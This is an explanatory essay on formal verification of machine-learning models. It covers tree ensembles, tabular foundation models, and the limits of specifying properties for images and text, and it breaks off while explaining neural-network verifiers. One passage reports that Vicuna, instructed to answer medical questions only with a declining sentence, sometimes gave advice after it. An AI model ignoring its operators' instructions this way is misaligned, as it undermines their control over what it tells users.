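# Whether the case for choosing verifiable models extends to perception, language and frontier AI

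## Why choose a model because it can be verified?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Given a row of data about a loan applicant, it might return a score or a class such as "repays" or "defaults". In a decision tree, each internal node compares one feature of the input with a threshold (is income below 30?) and sends the input down the left or right branch depending on the result. The leaf at the end of the path holds the answer. A single tree is usually a rather crude predictor, so practitioners combine tens or hundreds of them into a tree ensemble, which adds up the trees' outputs or takes a vote over them. Random forests train the trees separately. Gradient boosting, the method behind the popular libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, trains them one after another, so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

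A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and passes the result through a fixed function. The most common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Large networks have billions of weights, and people cannot follow their computation, so these networks are opaque models.

Developers normally judge a model by testing it on examples held back from training. This estimates how often the model errs but gives no assurance about inputs outside the test set. Formal verification gives that assurance by proving that the model meets a specification for every input in a stated set. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies it to models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One specification requires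 that stronger shaking, with all else equal, never lowers the model's score. Fairness can also be a specification. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, treat it as a search for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, and whose scores are as far apart as possible. If even their scores are close, the property holds. Otherwise, the pair is a counterexample.

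Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other specification. A model is locally robust at an input if no change to that input within a stated small distance alters the model's answer. Distance is usually measured with the L∞ norm, which allows every feature to change by up to some amount ε at the same time. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown".

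### The argument and its premises

The tractability argument holds that one should prefer a model because one can prove its important properties in reasonable time. It has three premises:

1. **Specification.** People can write down what must hold as an exact condition on inputs and outputs.
2. **Verification.** They can check that condition in practice for the preferred kind of model and not, or far less often, for its rival.
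3. **Accuracy.** The preferred kind of model does the task about as well as its rival.

If all three are true, the verifiable model gives up little and comes with a guarantee that the other model lacks, so it is the better choice. This conclusion applies to a particular task and pair of models, so it could be right for credit scoring and wrong for reading X-rays.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) turn the idea into a research programme in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. They propose training only models from classes that are easy to verify, instead of building better verifiers for whatever models people train.

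The case for verifiable models is easy to confuse with the more familiar case for interpretable models, whose computation a person can follow. Nobody can read a boosted ensemble of 300 trees with up to 256 leaves each, yet a verifier can prove things about it. A doctor's checklist with the entry "patient looks unwell" is easy to follow, but nobody can prove much about it because no one has specified which inputs count as looking unwell. A small decision tree is both interpretable and verifiable, which may be why people so often use one name for both properties.

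### How a verifier checks trees

Each comparison on the path to a leaf of a decision tree restricts one feature to one side of a threshold. The inputs that reach the leaf are therefore exactly those for which each feature lies in a particular interval, and they form a box in the input space. The tree divides the whole space into such boxes and gives the same answer for every input in a box.

This makes verifying a single tree almost trivial. To check local robustness, the verifier visits each leaf that gives a different answer, computes how far the input would have to move to enter that leaf's box, and keeps the smallest distance. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

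With several trees the boxes interact. Take an ensemble of two trees that add up to a credit score. Tree 1 gives −1 if income is below 30 and +1 otherwise. Tree 2 gives +0.4 if income is below 40 and −0.4 otherwise. Suppose the bank wants a proof that the score never falls below −1. The quick way is to add the lowest leaf of each tree, −1 and −0.4, for a total of −1.4, which proves nothing. But no applicant can reach both of those leaves, since one requires an income below 30 and the other an income of at least 40. The combinations that do occur are these:

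| Income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 30 | −1 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 30 to just under 40 | +1 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| 40 or more | +1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The true minimum is −0.6, and the property holds. Adding the minima gave a sound bound, because the score never goes below −1.4, but the bound was too loose to show whether the property holds. Finding the exact minimum (or maximum) requires searching for one leaf per tree so that the leaves' boxes all overlap and their values have the lowest (or highest) possible sum.

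There can be too many candidate combinations to check one by one. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) gives the number as 2^(d·B) for B trees of depth d, which is 2^600 for a hundred trees of depth six. The paper's tool, VoTE, depends on many of these combinations being impossible, like the discarded pair above, and on a program being able to enumerate the rest.

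Chen and colleagues organise the search more efficiently by treating each leaf as a point in a graph. They delete the leaves whose boxes lie outside the region of interest and draw a line between leaves of different trees whose boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, all of them share a common region. A combination of leaves is therefore possible exactly when every two of its members are joined by a line, which graph theorists call a clique. The verifier can then merge trees in small groups, replace each overlapping combination by its intersection (again a box), and add up the extreme values of the groups. In the credit example, merging tightens the bound from −1.4 to −0.6. With hundreds of trees, each round of merging tightens the bound, and the user can stop whenever it is good enough. Veritas, the tool that Devos and colleagues built, instead extends combinations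 leaf by leaf, always continuing with the one that could still produce the most extreme output.

Some specifications allow a shortcut. In the earthquake study, directly checking that stronger shaking never lowers the score took 480 seconds, because the solver had to compare the ensemble with itself at two different inputs. But the score is the sum of the outputs of 100 trees, so it is enough to check that stronger shaking never lowers the output of any individual tree. If a tree fails this check, the ensemble may still meet the specification, because the other trees might compensate.

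### Worst-case theory does not favour trees

No theorem shows that tree ensembles are easy to verify and networks hard. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that the basic question of whether any input makes an ensemble's output positive is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

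The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three variables. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false, and the leaf at the end of that path has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. All other leaves have the value +1. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the trees add up to m. If it violates even one, that clause's tree contributes −m and the others add at most m − 1, so the sum is negative. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether the ensemble's output can be positive would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

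*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver for ReLU networks, proved that verifying these networks is also NP-complete. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a solver may have to work through 2^n linear problems for a network with n ReLUs (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Simplifying the networks does not help much, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer (*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, 2021). An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a bound missing from an earlier proof and extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLUs.

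So any advantage trees have is practical, and it probably comes from the shape of the pieces. Each split in a tree tests one feature, so checking whether pieces overlap means comparing a few numbers. A ReLU depends on a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, so its boundary cuts through the input space at an angle, and checking whether a given pattern of active units is possible means solving a linear program. Chen and colleagues also identify a family of easy cases. With K trees, at most n leaves per tree and d features, exact verification takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. For a table with a small, fixed number of columns, (2Kn)^d is polynomial.

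### How fast verification is in practice

Chen and colleagues compared their method with an exact one that uses a general-purpose optimiser. They tested both on a model of 300 trees of depth eight, trained on HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 features. The exact method took 68 minutes per example and theirs took 1.29 seconds, but their method was less precise. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1, it guaranteed on average that no change smaller than 0.0022 could flip the model's answer, while the true figure was 0.0028. For a breast-cancer model of four trees, the exact method took only about a hundredth of a second.

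Devos and colleagues later retrained the models, repeated the comparison with a newer optimiser and added Veritas. The percentages show how much of the true safe distance each approximate method guaranteed.

| Dataset | Exact method | Method of Chen and colleagues | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 2.87 s (46%) | 1.45 s (88%) |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 37.3 s | 2.88 s (57%) | 0.51 s (99%) |
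| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 30.2 s | 4.26 s (84%) | 2.21 s (86%) |
| Webspam | 36.2 s | 1.17 s (69%) | 1.34 s (95%) |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 only | 0.66 s | 0.07 s (92%) | 1.60 s (95%) |

Devos and colleagues found that Veritas was 13 to 1,828 times faster than the exact method on six of their seven datasets. On the seventh, the digits 2 and 6, the exact method was faster even though the model had 1,000 trees, and they do not know why. Speed matters because robustness must be checked separately for each input. They estimate that checking 100,000 examples with the exact method would take between 11 and 2,890 days.

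These results are good, but *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time still grows exponentially with the size of the model. Times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. The measurements also compare tree verifiers only with one another. They show that people can check tree ensembles of a useful size, which is half of the verification premise. The other half, that networks for the same task can't feasibly be verified, needs evidence about networks.

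Verifiability lets us find out quickly whether a model has a property, but it doesn't give the model that property. Kantchelian and colleagues measured how small a change could fool various models that classify handwritten digits, and found that tree ensembles were the most brittle, worse than a three-layer neural network. They then trained a boosted ensemble with more than 11 million extra inputs constructed to confuse it, which made it the most robust model in their benchmark, with no loss of accuracy.

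### Training trees so that they are easy to check

Calzavara and colleagues avoid exponential verification time by restricting the trees. Verifying an ensemble is hard because an attack on one tree may interfere with an attack on another. In the credit example, suppose an applicant has an income of 35 and an attacker can shift incomes by up to 6. Moving the income to 29 changes the leaf in tree 1, and moving it to 41 changes the leaf in tree 2, but no single move does both. If the attacker can shift incomes by only 4, this conflict cannot arise for any applicant, because the thresholds of 30 and 40 are too far apart for any income to be within 4 of both.

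In a large-spread ensemble, whenever two different trees use the same feature, their thresholds differ by more than 2k, where k is the largest change that the attacker can make. Attacks on different trees then involve different features, so the verifier can analyse each tree separately and combine the results. For an ensemble that takes a majority vote, the verifier finds the smallest successful attack on each tree, sorts these by size, and checks whether the attacker can combine enough of them to flip the majority without exceeding k. This takes time of order N + m log m for an ensemble with N nodes and m trees.

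Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees violated the condition because the same few important features recurred with the same thresholds. Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is itself NP-hard, so their training algorithm picks trees greedily and moves clashing thresholds apart. In a sense, this shifts the hard problem from verification to training, where developers face it only once and can accept an approximate solution.

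In a test on handwritten digits (2 against 6, with 101 trees), verifying the verifiable ensemble on the whole test set took 129 seconds. A leading verifier for ordinary ensembles, limited to two minutes per input, took 22,220 seconds on a forest of the same size and left 168 inputs undecided. Accuracy fell by at most 0.03 in most settings, but it fell from 0.98 to 0.88 on a malware dataset, and from 0.94 to 0.85 on web spam with the largest attack.

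Results look better for boosted trees. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) modifies LightGBM to skip thresholds too close to those already in use, which produces a "large-spread" ensemble. When the attacker's change is measured by the L∞ norm, verifying this ensemble takes linear time, and its accuracy matched ordinary boosting on all three datasets. On web spam, with the largest change tested, an ordinary verifier could only place a standard ensemble's share of correct and robust answers between 0.61 and about 0.97, while the large-spread ensemble's share could be computed exactly, at 0.96. Under other measures, such as the number of features changed, verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread boosted ensembles, though the paper's algorithm was fast in practice and the restriction lowered accuracy by at most 0.03.

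Two limits matter for the wider argument. The developer has to fix the size of the attack before training, and the polynomial-time guarantee covers only local robustness, so it does not extend to proofs of fairness.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for using simpler models in important decisions is that people can understand them, rather than that their properties can be proved. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects to deploying an opaque model in areas such as criminal justice or healthcare and then using a second method to explain its outputs. An explanation that agreed with the opaque model on every input would amount to a copy of it, so any explanation simple enough to be useful is likely to be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it does not know where. Rudin proposes building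 models that are interpretable from the start.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. According to the paper, the field developed around low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative.

The main reply is that an equally accurate interpretable model may not exist. Where an opaque model makes clearly fewer mistakes, refusing to use it also harms people, such as patients whose tumours the simpler model misses. Doctors accepted a similar trade-off when they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it was effective. The reply is a good argument against banning all opaque models, but it doesn't apply where the simpler model is just as good. Rudin's complaint is partly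 that people assume a gap in accuracy without checking for one. The dispute therefore depends on how accurate the models are, as the tractability argument does.

### Are trees still accurate enough on tables?

For data in tables, the accuracy premise used to be widely accepted. Deep learning took over images, sound and language, while boosted trees remained the default for tables. The change came with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on vast numbers of tables, often synthetic ones. Such a network takes a user's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

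*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) names TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 as the leading models of this kind on TabArena, a continually updated benchmark. It also keeps CatBoost as a strong tree baseline because it performs very well without tuning. Rankings in this area go out of date quickly, and the reference list of *TabReliBench* (2026) already includes TabPFN-3.5 and a newer rival, TabFM, both from September 2026.

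Comparisons from 2026 still include boosted trees as serious competitors. *OmniTabBench* (2026) compares eight models and reports results for all eight on 1,815 datasets, about twelve times as many as an earlier evaluation of TabPFN covered. It runs every model at default settings, so it measures performance without tuning and may favour whichever model needs the least. *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026) compares XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost with several foundation models, including TabPFN-3, on irrigation data. Models that cannot fit the full table in memory receive only a sample of its rows, which tends to handicap networks that take the training data as input.

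*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) hints that the foundation models are more accurate in some cases. It covers distilling them, which means training boosted trees to imitate them. Part of the appeal is that trees run on ordinary processors with little computation, but distillation makes most sense if the foundation model predicts better than trees trained directly on the data. It also suggests a way to preserve the accuracy premise, since the result is a tree ensemble and the verifiers described above apply to it.

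The premise should be tested by comparing the best opaque model for the table with the ensemble that somebody will actually verify, which may be smaller or more restricted than the one that wins benchmarks. On HIGGS, the ensemble that Chen and colleagues trained for robustness scored 0.709, against 0.760 for the ordinary one, and the large-spread forest for malware lost ten points. Losses of that size could easily matter more than the difference between boosted trees and foundation models. With large-spread boosting against L∞ changes, there was no loss on the datasets tested. The premise therefore remains plausible for tables, but a bank or a hospital can no longer assume it and would need to train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them.

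## What changes when the input is an image or a text?

Each column of a loan table means something by itself. An income of 28,000 is a fact about the applicant whatever the other columns hold. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels also fits into a table row, with 3,072 columns for the red, green and blue levels of its pixels, but nobody can tell what the photograph shows from a value of 203 in column 1,517. A developer can still train a random forest on such rows and run the verifiers for tree ensembles on it, but the forest will often be wrong.

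### How accurate trees are on photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. The table below draws on four papers. *Least Squares Revisited* (2013) and *Deep Forest* (2017) provide historical context. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) and *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* (2024) are later attempts to make readable models competitive.

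| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pixels | 37.32% | *Deep Forest* |
| Plain neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 42.20% | *Deep Forest* |
| Random forest | 43.03% | *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* |
| Random forest | 50.17% | *Deep Forest* |
| Forests stacked in layers (gcForest) | 69.00% | *Deep Forest* |
| Combined Tsetlin machines | 82.8% | *An Optimized Toolbox* |
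| Linear regression on convolution features | over 85% | *Least Squares Revisited* |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network | 93.57% | *Deep Forest* |
| Network with 632 million parameters | 99.9% | *An Optimized Toolbox* |

A Tsetlin machine learns logical clauses over true-or-false features, and a person can read each clause. The accuracy of these machines on photographs rose from about 61% in 2020 to 82.8% in 2024, when the developers combined specialised machines that used seven different ways of turning pixels into true-or-false values. The combined system still misclassifies about one photograph in six, while the large network misclassifies one in a thousand. That gap is far too wide to call the models equally good, whereas on tables the dispute is over a few points of accuracy.

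The plain neural network did worse than either random forest, so a model does not do well just because it is a neural network. The linear regression in the 2013 paper is about as simple as a model can be, yet it beat every tree method in the table. Its inputs were features computed from the image rather than raw pixels. To compute them, the researchers used convolution, which means they slid several hundred small patterns, called filters, across each image and recorded how strongly each pattern matched at each place. A resulting feature might be "there is an edge like this one near the top left", and a weighted sum of such features is a reasonable guide to what the picture shows.

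A weighted sum of pixels is a poor way to recognise objects, because the same pixel can show something different in each photograph. Between a photograph of a white dog on a dark sofa and one of a black dog on snow, nearly every pixel switches between bright and dark, yet both show a dog. Shifting either photograph three pixels to the left makes each input to the model describe a different part of the scene. A decision tree that tests whether single pixels are brighter than a threshold has to relearn "dog" for each colour, position and size, and there are far too few training examples to cover every combination. Handwritten digits are easier because the standard dataset centres them and scales them to the same size, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image. That is probably why the tree ensembles in the earlier verification experiments could handle them.

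Computing good features first and putting a tree on top improves accuracy, but it removes much of what made trees easy to verify. A convolution output is a weighted sum of many pixels, so a split on it has a slanted boundary in pixel space, like a ReLU's, and the tree no longer divides the images into boxes. The verifier can still prove things about the features quickly, but a proof about images must also cover the feature computation. This applies to the convolutional trees in *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, which clearly beat ordinary forests but, according to the paper, perform well below deep networks. It applies even more to features learned by a deep network.

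*Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) instead has a large vision-language model answer the question at each node of a readable decision tree. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this method reached 75.40% on CIFAR-10 and 52.05% on German traffic signs. The path through the tree is easy to follow, but an opaque model chooses each branch, so a proof about the tree would have to assume that the model's answers are correct. Networks that pass their predictions through named concepts have a similar problem.

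### How far counting words goes

The most transparent language model is a table of counts. An n-gram model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the n − 1 tokens before it:

P(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

If "is allergic to" occurs 400 times in the training text and "penicillin" follows it 300 times, the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.75. Anyone can check the prediction by looking up the 400 passages.

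Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, extended this method to contexts of any length, using an index of 5 trillion tokens. For each prediction, the ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the training text and counts what follows it. They tested it on documents written by people, using 360 billion tokens of training text from which they had removed documents that overlapped with the test. The ∞-gram model gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a conventional 5-gram model.

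The model's accuracy of 47% is better than one might expect, and it rises above 75% when the matching context is at least 15 tokens long. The model is good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names. But in at least half of all cases the longest match is six tokens or fewer, and everything before those tokens has no effect on the prediction. If a question is about a spaniel that is allergic to something, and the longest match is "is allergic to", the model ignores the word "spaniel" when it predicts what comes next. Context is lost in this way through most of a question that nobody has worded the same way before.

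The ∞-gram model is also hard to compare fairly with neural models. The usual measure is perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next and becomes infinite if any of those probabilities is zero. The ∞-gram model produces zeros, so Liu and colleagues did not compute its perplexity. Instead, they mixed its predictions with those of neural models, including Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, and cut perplexity by as much as 73%. Counting evidently captures information that those networks missed. The ∞-gram model is useful as a supplement to a neural network, but the mixture is no longer transparent.

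Neural models do better because they don't need an exact match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies a circuit in which two layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, search the prompt for a pattern like the current one and copy what came next. If only exact matches counted, the circuit would behave like a table of counts. The paper proves that it can also give weight to contexts that match only partly, much as older n-gram models smoothed their counts to cope with rare phrases. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) gives the corresponding reasons why n-gram models fall short even as models of human readers: they use far less context than people do, and they generalise very little to contexts missing from their training text. (Large networks have the opposite fault for that purpose, since they may remember far more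 than people can.)

The accuracy premise therefore fails for photographs and open-ended text. It can still hold when someone has already turned the text into meaningful columns, as in the web-spam data that researchers used to test tree verifiers.

### Why nobody can write "shows a pedestrian" in pixels

Suppose an accurate and easily verified image model turned up tomorrow. Someone would still have to state what to prove. For a credit model f, the requirement that risk must not fall as debt rises is short:

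for all applicants x and x′ that differ only in debt, if debt(x′) ≥ debt(x), then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

For a model that takes tabular data, the property to be proved can be stated using only the columns and the model's output. The equivalent for a car's pedestrian detector f would be "for every image x that shows a pedestrian, f(x) reports a pedestrian", but "shows a pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixels. A program that could decide whether any grid of pixels shows a pedestrian would be a perfect detector, and the car could use it instead of f. Labelled photographs can't replace the definition, because they are only some of the images that show a pedestrian and a proof must cover all of them.

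Text has the same problem. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks. Users can phrase that question in endlessly many ways, and the answers are hard to specify too. The researchers instructed a chatbot called Vicuna to reply to medical questions only with a sentence declining to give advice, but it sometimes gave the advice after that sentence. Those answers would have met a specification that required only that the sentence appear.

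Researchers work around this by replacing the set they care about with one they can write down. The replacement may contain inputs that don't belong, in which case the proof requires the model to answer them wrongly, or it may leave out most of the inputs that matter.

### Small changes to pixels and camera position

The most common replacement is local robustness around one correctly classified photograph, where ε limits the change to each colour value. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes many such specifications. In one, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Another, fairly close to the pedestrian requirement, requires an object detector to keep at least one box that identifies the same object with enough confidence under every small change to the image.

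Such a proof covers any attack or burst of sensor noise within ε of that photograph, but not the same pedestrian half a second later. If a white stripe on dark asphalt moves sideways by one pixel, the values along its edge change by far more than one step, and the new image lies outside the set. Making ε larger doesn't solve this, because the set then also includes images that no longer look like the original. Each proof also applies to only one photograph. The competition's traffic-sign specifications use three photographs per network, each with five values of ε.

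MetaRoom, another set of specifications in the competition, replaces arbitrary pixel changes with camera movement. Its designers used dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes to compute what a camera would see as it moved forwards and backwards by about 0.00001 metres, or rotated by about 0.00025 degrees. They recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel took. The specification requires the network, which sorts objects into 20 classes, to give the correct label for every image within those bounds.

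If the scan is accurate, a proof would show that no camera movement within that range changes the label. This is a claim about the physical world, which a proof about pixel changes alone does not provide. But the range is a hundredth of a millimetre in each direction, so covering one centimetre of travel would take 500 such specifications. Those would cover only one object, in one scene, with the camera moving along one line and the lights and furniture unchanged. The bounds also let each pixel vary independently, so they include many images that no camera position produces. A network could therefore label every real view correctly and still fail the test, just as adding up the lowest leaf of each tree gave too low a bound in the credit example.

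### Images that a network generates

A more ambitious approach describes the scene in a few meaningful numbers and uses a network to generate the image from them. In the competition's cGAN specifications, a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. Another network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs. If all five inputs stay within small ranges, the estimate must stay within a range that has the same centre as the input distance's range but is slightly wider.

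People want a perception system's estimated distance to roughly equal the true distance, and here that condition is written as a pair of inequalities. A proof would show only that the two networks agree about generated images. If the generator draws vehicles at 20 metres too large and the discriminator has learned to estimate 20 metres for vehicles of that size, the property holds, but the discriminator could still misjudge the distance of a real vehicle. This limits how well the idea applies to cameras, but it isn't a flaw in the benchmark, whose stated purpose is to check generative networks. The competition also includes a milder version, in which a generator slants a given handwritten digit in various ways and a classifier must still recognise it.

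*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used a generator to check a whole control system, in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The aircraft's state is its distance from the centre line and its heading error. The generator turns that state, together with two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, into an image. The controller turns the image into a steering command, and a model of the aircraft gives the next state. One can then seek a proof that the aircraft never strays more than a certain distance from the line, without having to define that property in terms of pixels.

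According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the earlier researchers had to simplify the camera images drastically, shrinking them from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, which is 128 numbers instead of 216,000. They also replaced their original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. The result covers glare, snow or another aircraft on the taxiway only if the generator happens to draw them, and two numbers can encode little of that variation. Nobody can prove that the generator covers what a real camera will capture, because that would again require a definition of the real images.

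### Boxes around sentences

A sentence can't be changed by a tiny amount in the way that a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so researchers usually verify properties of text using an embedding. This is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a sentence, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The safeNLP specifications, which Casadio and colleagues contributed to the competition, use embeddings of 30 numbers. A small network takes these numbers as input and predicts whether the sentence asks about the chatbot's identity or, in a second dataset, whether it is a medical question.

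For each such question in the data, a program makes variants by introducing typing errors, changing words and asking Vicuna to rephrase it. The program embeds them all and finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings. The verifier must then show that the network gives the right class at every point in the box.

Almost none of the infinitely many points in a box correspond to sentences, and the embedding cannot be inverted to find which sentences, if any, lie there. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap and measured its effect. They first put very small boxes of equal width around each sentence. A verifier succeeded on 89% of the boxes for the identity questions and 98% for the medical ones. But the boxes contained only 1.95% of the machine-made variants of the identity questions and 10 of the 11,209 variants of the medical ones. Boxes ten times as wide contained 38% and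 28% of the variants, but the same verifier succeeded on none of the identity boxes and only 5% of the medical ones.

Boxes shaped by the variants worked better, especially once the researchers trained the network on them and dropped variants whose embeddings lay too far from the original. The proved boxes then held 21.65% of the test variants for identity questions and 70.6% for medical ones. A program produced the test variants in the same way as the ones that shaped the boxes, so real users' wordings may well fall outside the boxes more often, and the guarantee doesn't cover those that do.

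The boxes can also contain sentences of the wrong class, though at most 3 of 3,400 boxes held a known one. The variants themselves are a bigger worry. Two people checked a sample and judged that 70% to 88% of Vicuna's rephrasings, depending on the dataset and the judge, clearly kept their class, but they often disagreed about which ones. One rephrasing turned a user's "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" If a rephrasing changes the sentence's class, the specification requires the network to misclassify it, and a successful proof guarantees that it will.

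### What a faster verifier would change

Better verifiers do help. On the same medical network, Casadio and colleagues verified 57% of the boxes with one tool, 82% with a second and 88% with a third. Faster tools would also make it practical to lay MetaRoom's tiny intervals end to end, or to check the taxiing aircraft with larger images, so researchers could use sets that leave out less.

But someone still has to choose the sets of inputs to verify. A verifier takes the box, the generator or the range of camera positions as given, so even a faster one can't detect that a rephrasing changed the meaning or that the generator never produces snow. People can only find these errors by examining samples of sentences and roads, which is the kind of evidence that formal verification was meant to improve on.

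The same holds for every kind of model they verify. The proofs about handwritten digits and tree ensembles were also about small changes to pixels. If someone trained a tree ensemble that matched the best network on photographs, a verifier might prove its local robustness in seconds. But that would bring "every pedestrian is detected" no closer to being a condition that anyone could check.

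## How large a neural network can be verified?

The verification premise still needs evidence about neural networks, and that evidence has changed over the years. When Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 specifications for these networks in less than two minutes each.

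Today's best verifiers compute a quick but pessimistic estimate of what the network can output, then split the problem into cases wherever that estimate is too pessimistic to give an answer.

### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with lower and upper bounds on each input and computes bounds on every unit, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the upper bound is calculated from the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. The lower bound is calculated the other way round. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. If every output within the final bounds meets the specification, the network is proven to meet it for all inputs in the starting ranges. The whole calculation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

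IBP is sound, but its ranges are often far too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1]. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. IBP gives a range of [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, and adds these to get [−4, 4] for z. But y₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then y₂ is 0. Substituting the inputs gives z = 2x₁, so the true range is [−2, 2]. IBP's range is too wide because it treats y₁ and y₂ as if they could vary independently. Adding up the lowest leaves of two trees makes the same mistake when no applicant can reach both.

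The error compounds with depth. Suppose that every layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, as the first one does. The true range of the first output and the range that IBP computes then drift apart:

| Number of layers | True range | IBP's range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±2 | ±4 |
| 4 | ±4 | ±16 |
| 10 | ±32 | ±1,024 |
| 20 | ±1,024 | ±1,048,576 |

In general, IBP's ranges grow roughly as ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius (the long-run growth factor) of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Here ρ is 2. To prove local robustness, a verifier must show that the correct class keeps the highest score, which it can't do with ranges a thousand times too wide.

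### Tracing the output back to the inputs

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps the dependence that IBP loses. It starts at the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until it has a bound that is a linear function of the original inputs, like 2x₁ above. For layers that only compute weighted sums, the bound is exact. ReLUs are harder because they are not linear, so CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input y can range from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

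λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

If y can't change sign, the ReLU is always active or always inactive, and CROWN needs no approximation.

With ReLUs added, the example becomes z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The true maximum of z is 2, but IBP gives an upper bound of 4. For CROWN, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line for each is y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives z ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter than IBP's but still above the true maximum.

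The lower bound depends heavily on the slope λ. With λ = 1 for both ReLUs, z ≥ y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which only shows that z is at least −2. With λ = 0, z ≥ 0, which is exact. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Suppose the specification says that z never exceeds 2.5. CROWN's bound of 3 neither proves this nor refutes it. Branch and bound then picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive, considers the two possibilities separately, and computes a new bound for each. Where a bound is still too high, it splits again:

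| Case | Upper bound on z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | undecided |
| y₁ negative | 2 | proved |
| y₁ zero or positive | 3 | undecided, so split on y₂ |
| y₁ zero or positive, y₂ negative | 2 | proved |
| y₁ and y₂ both zero or positive | 2 | proved |

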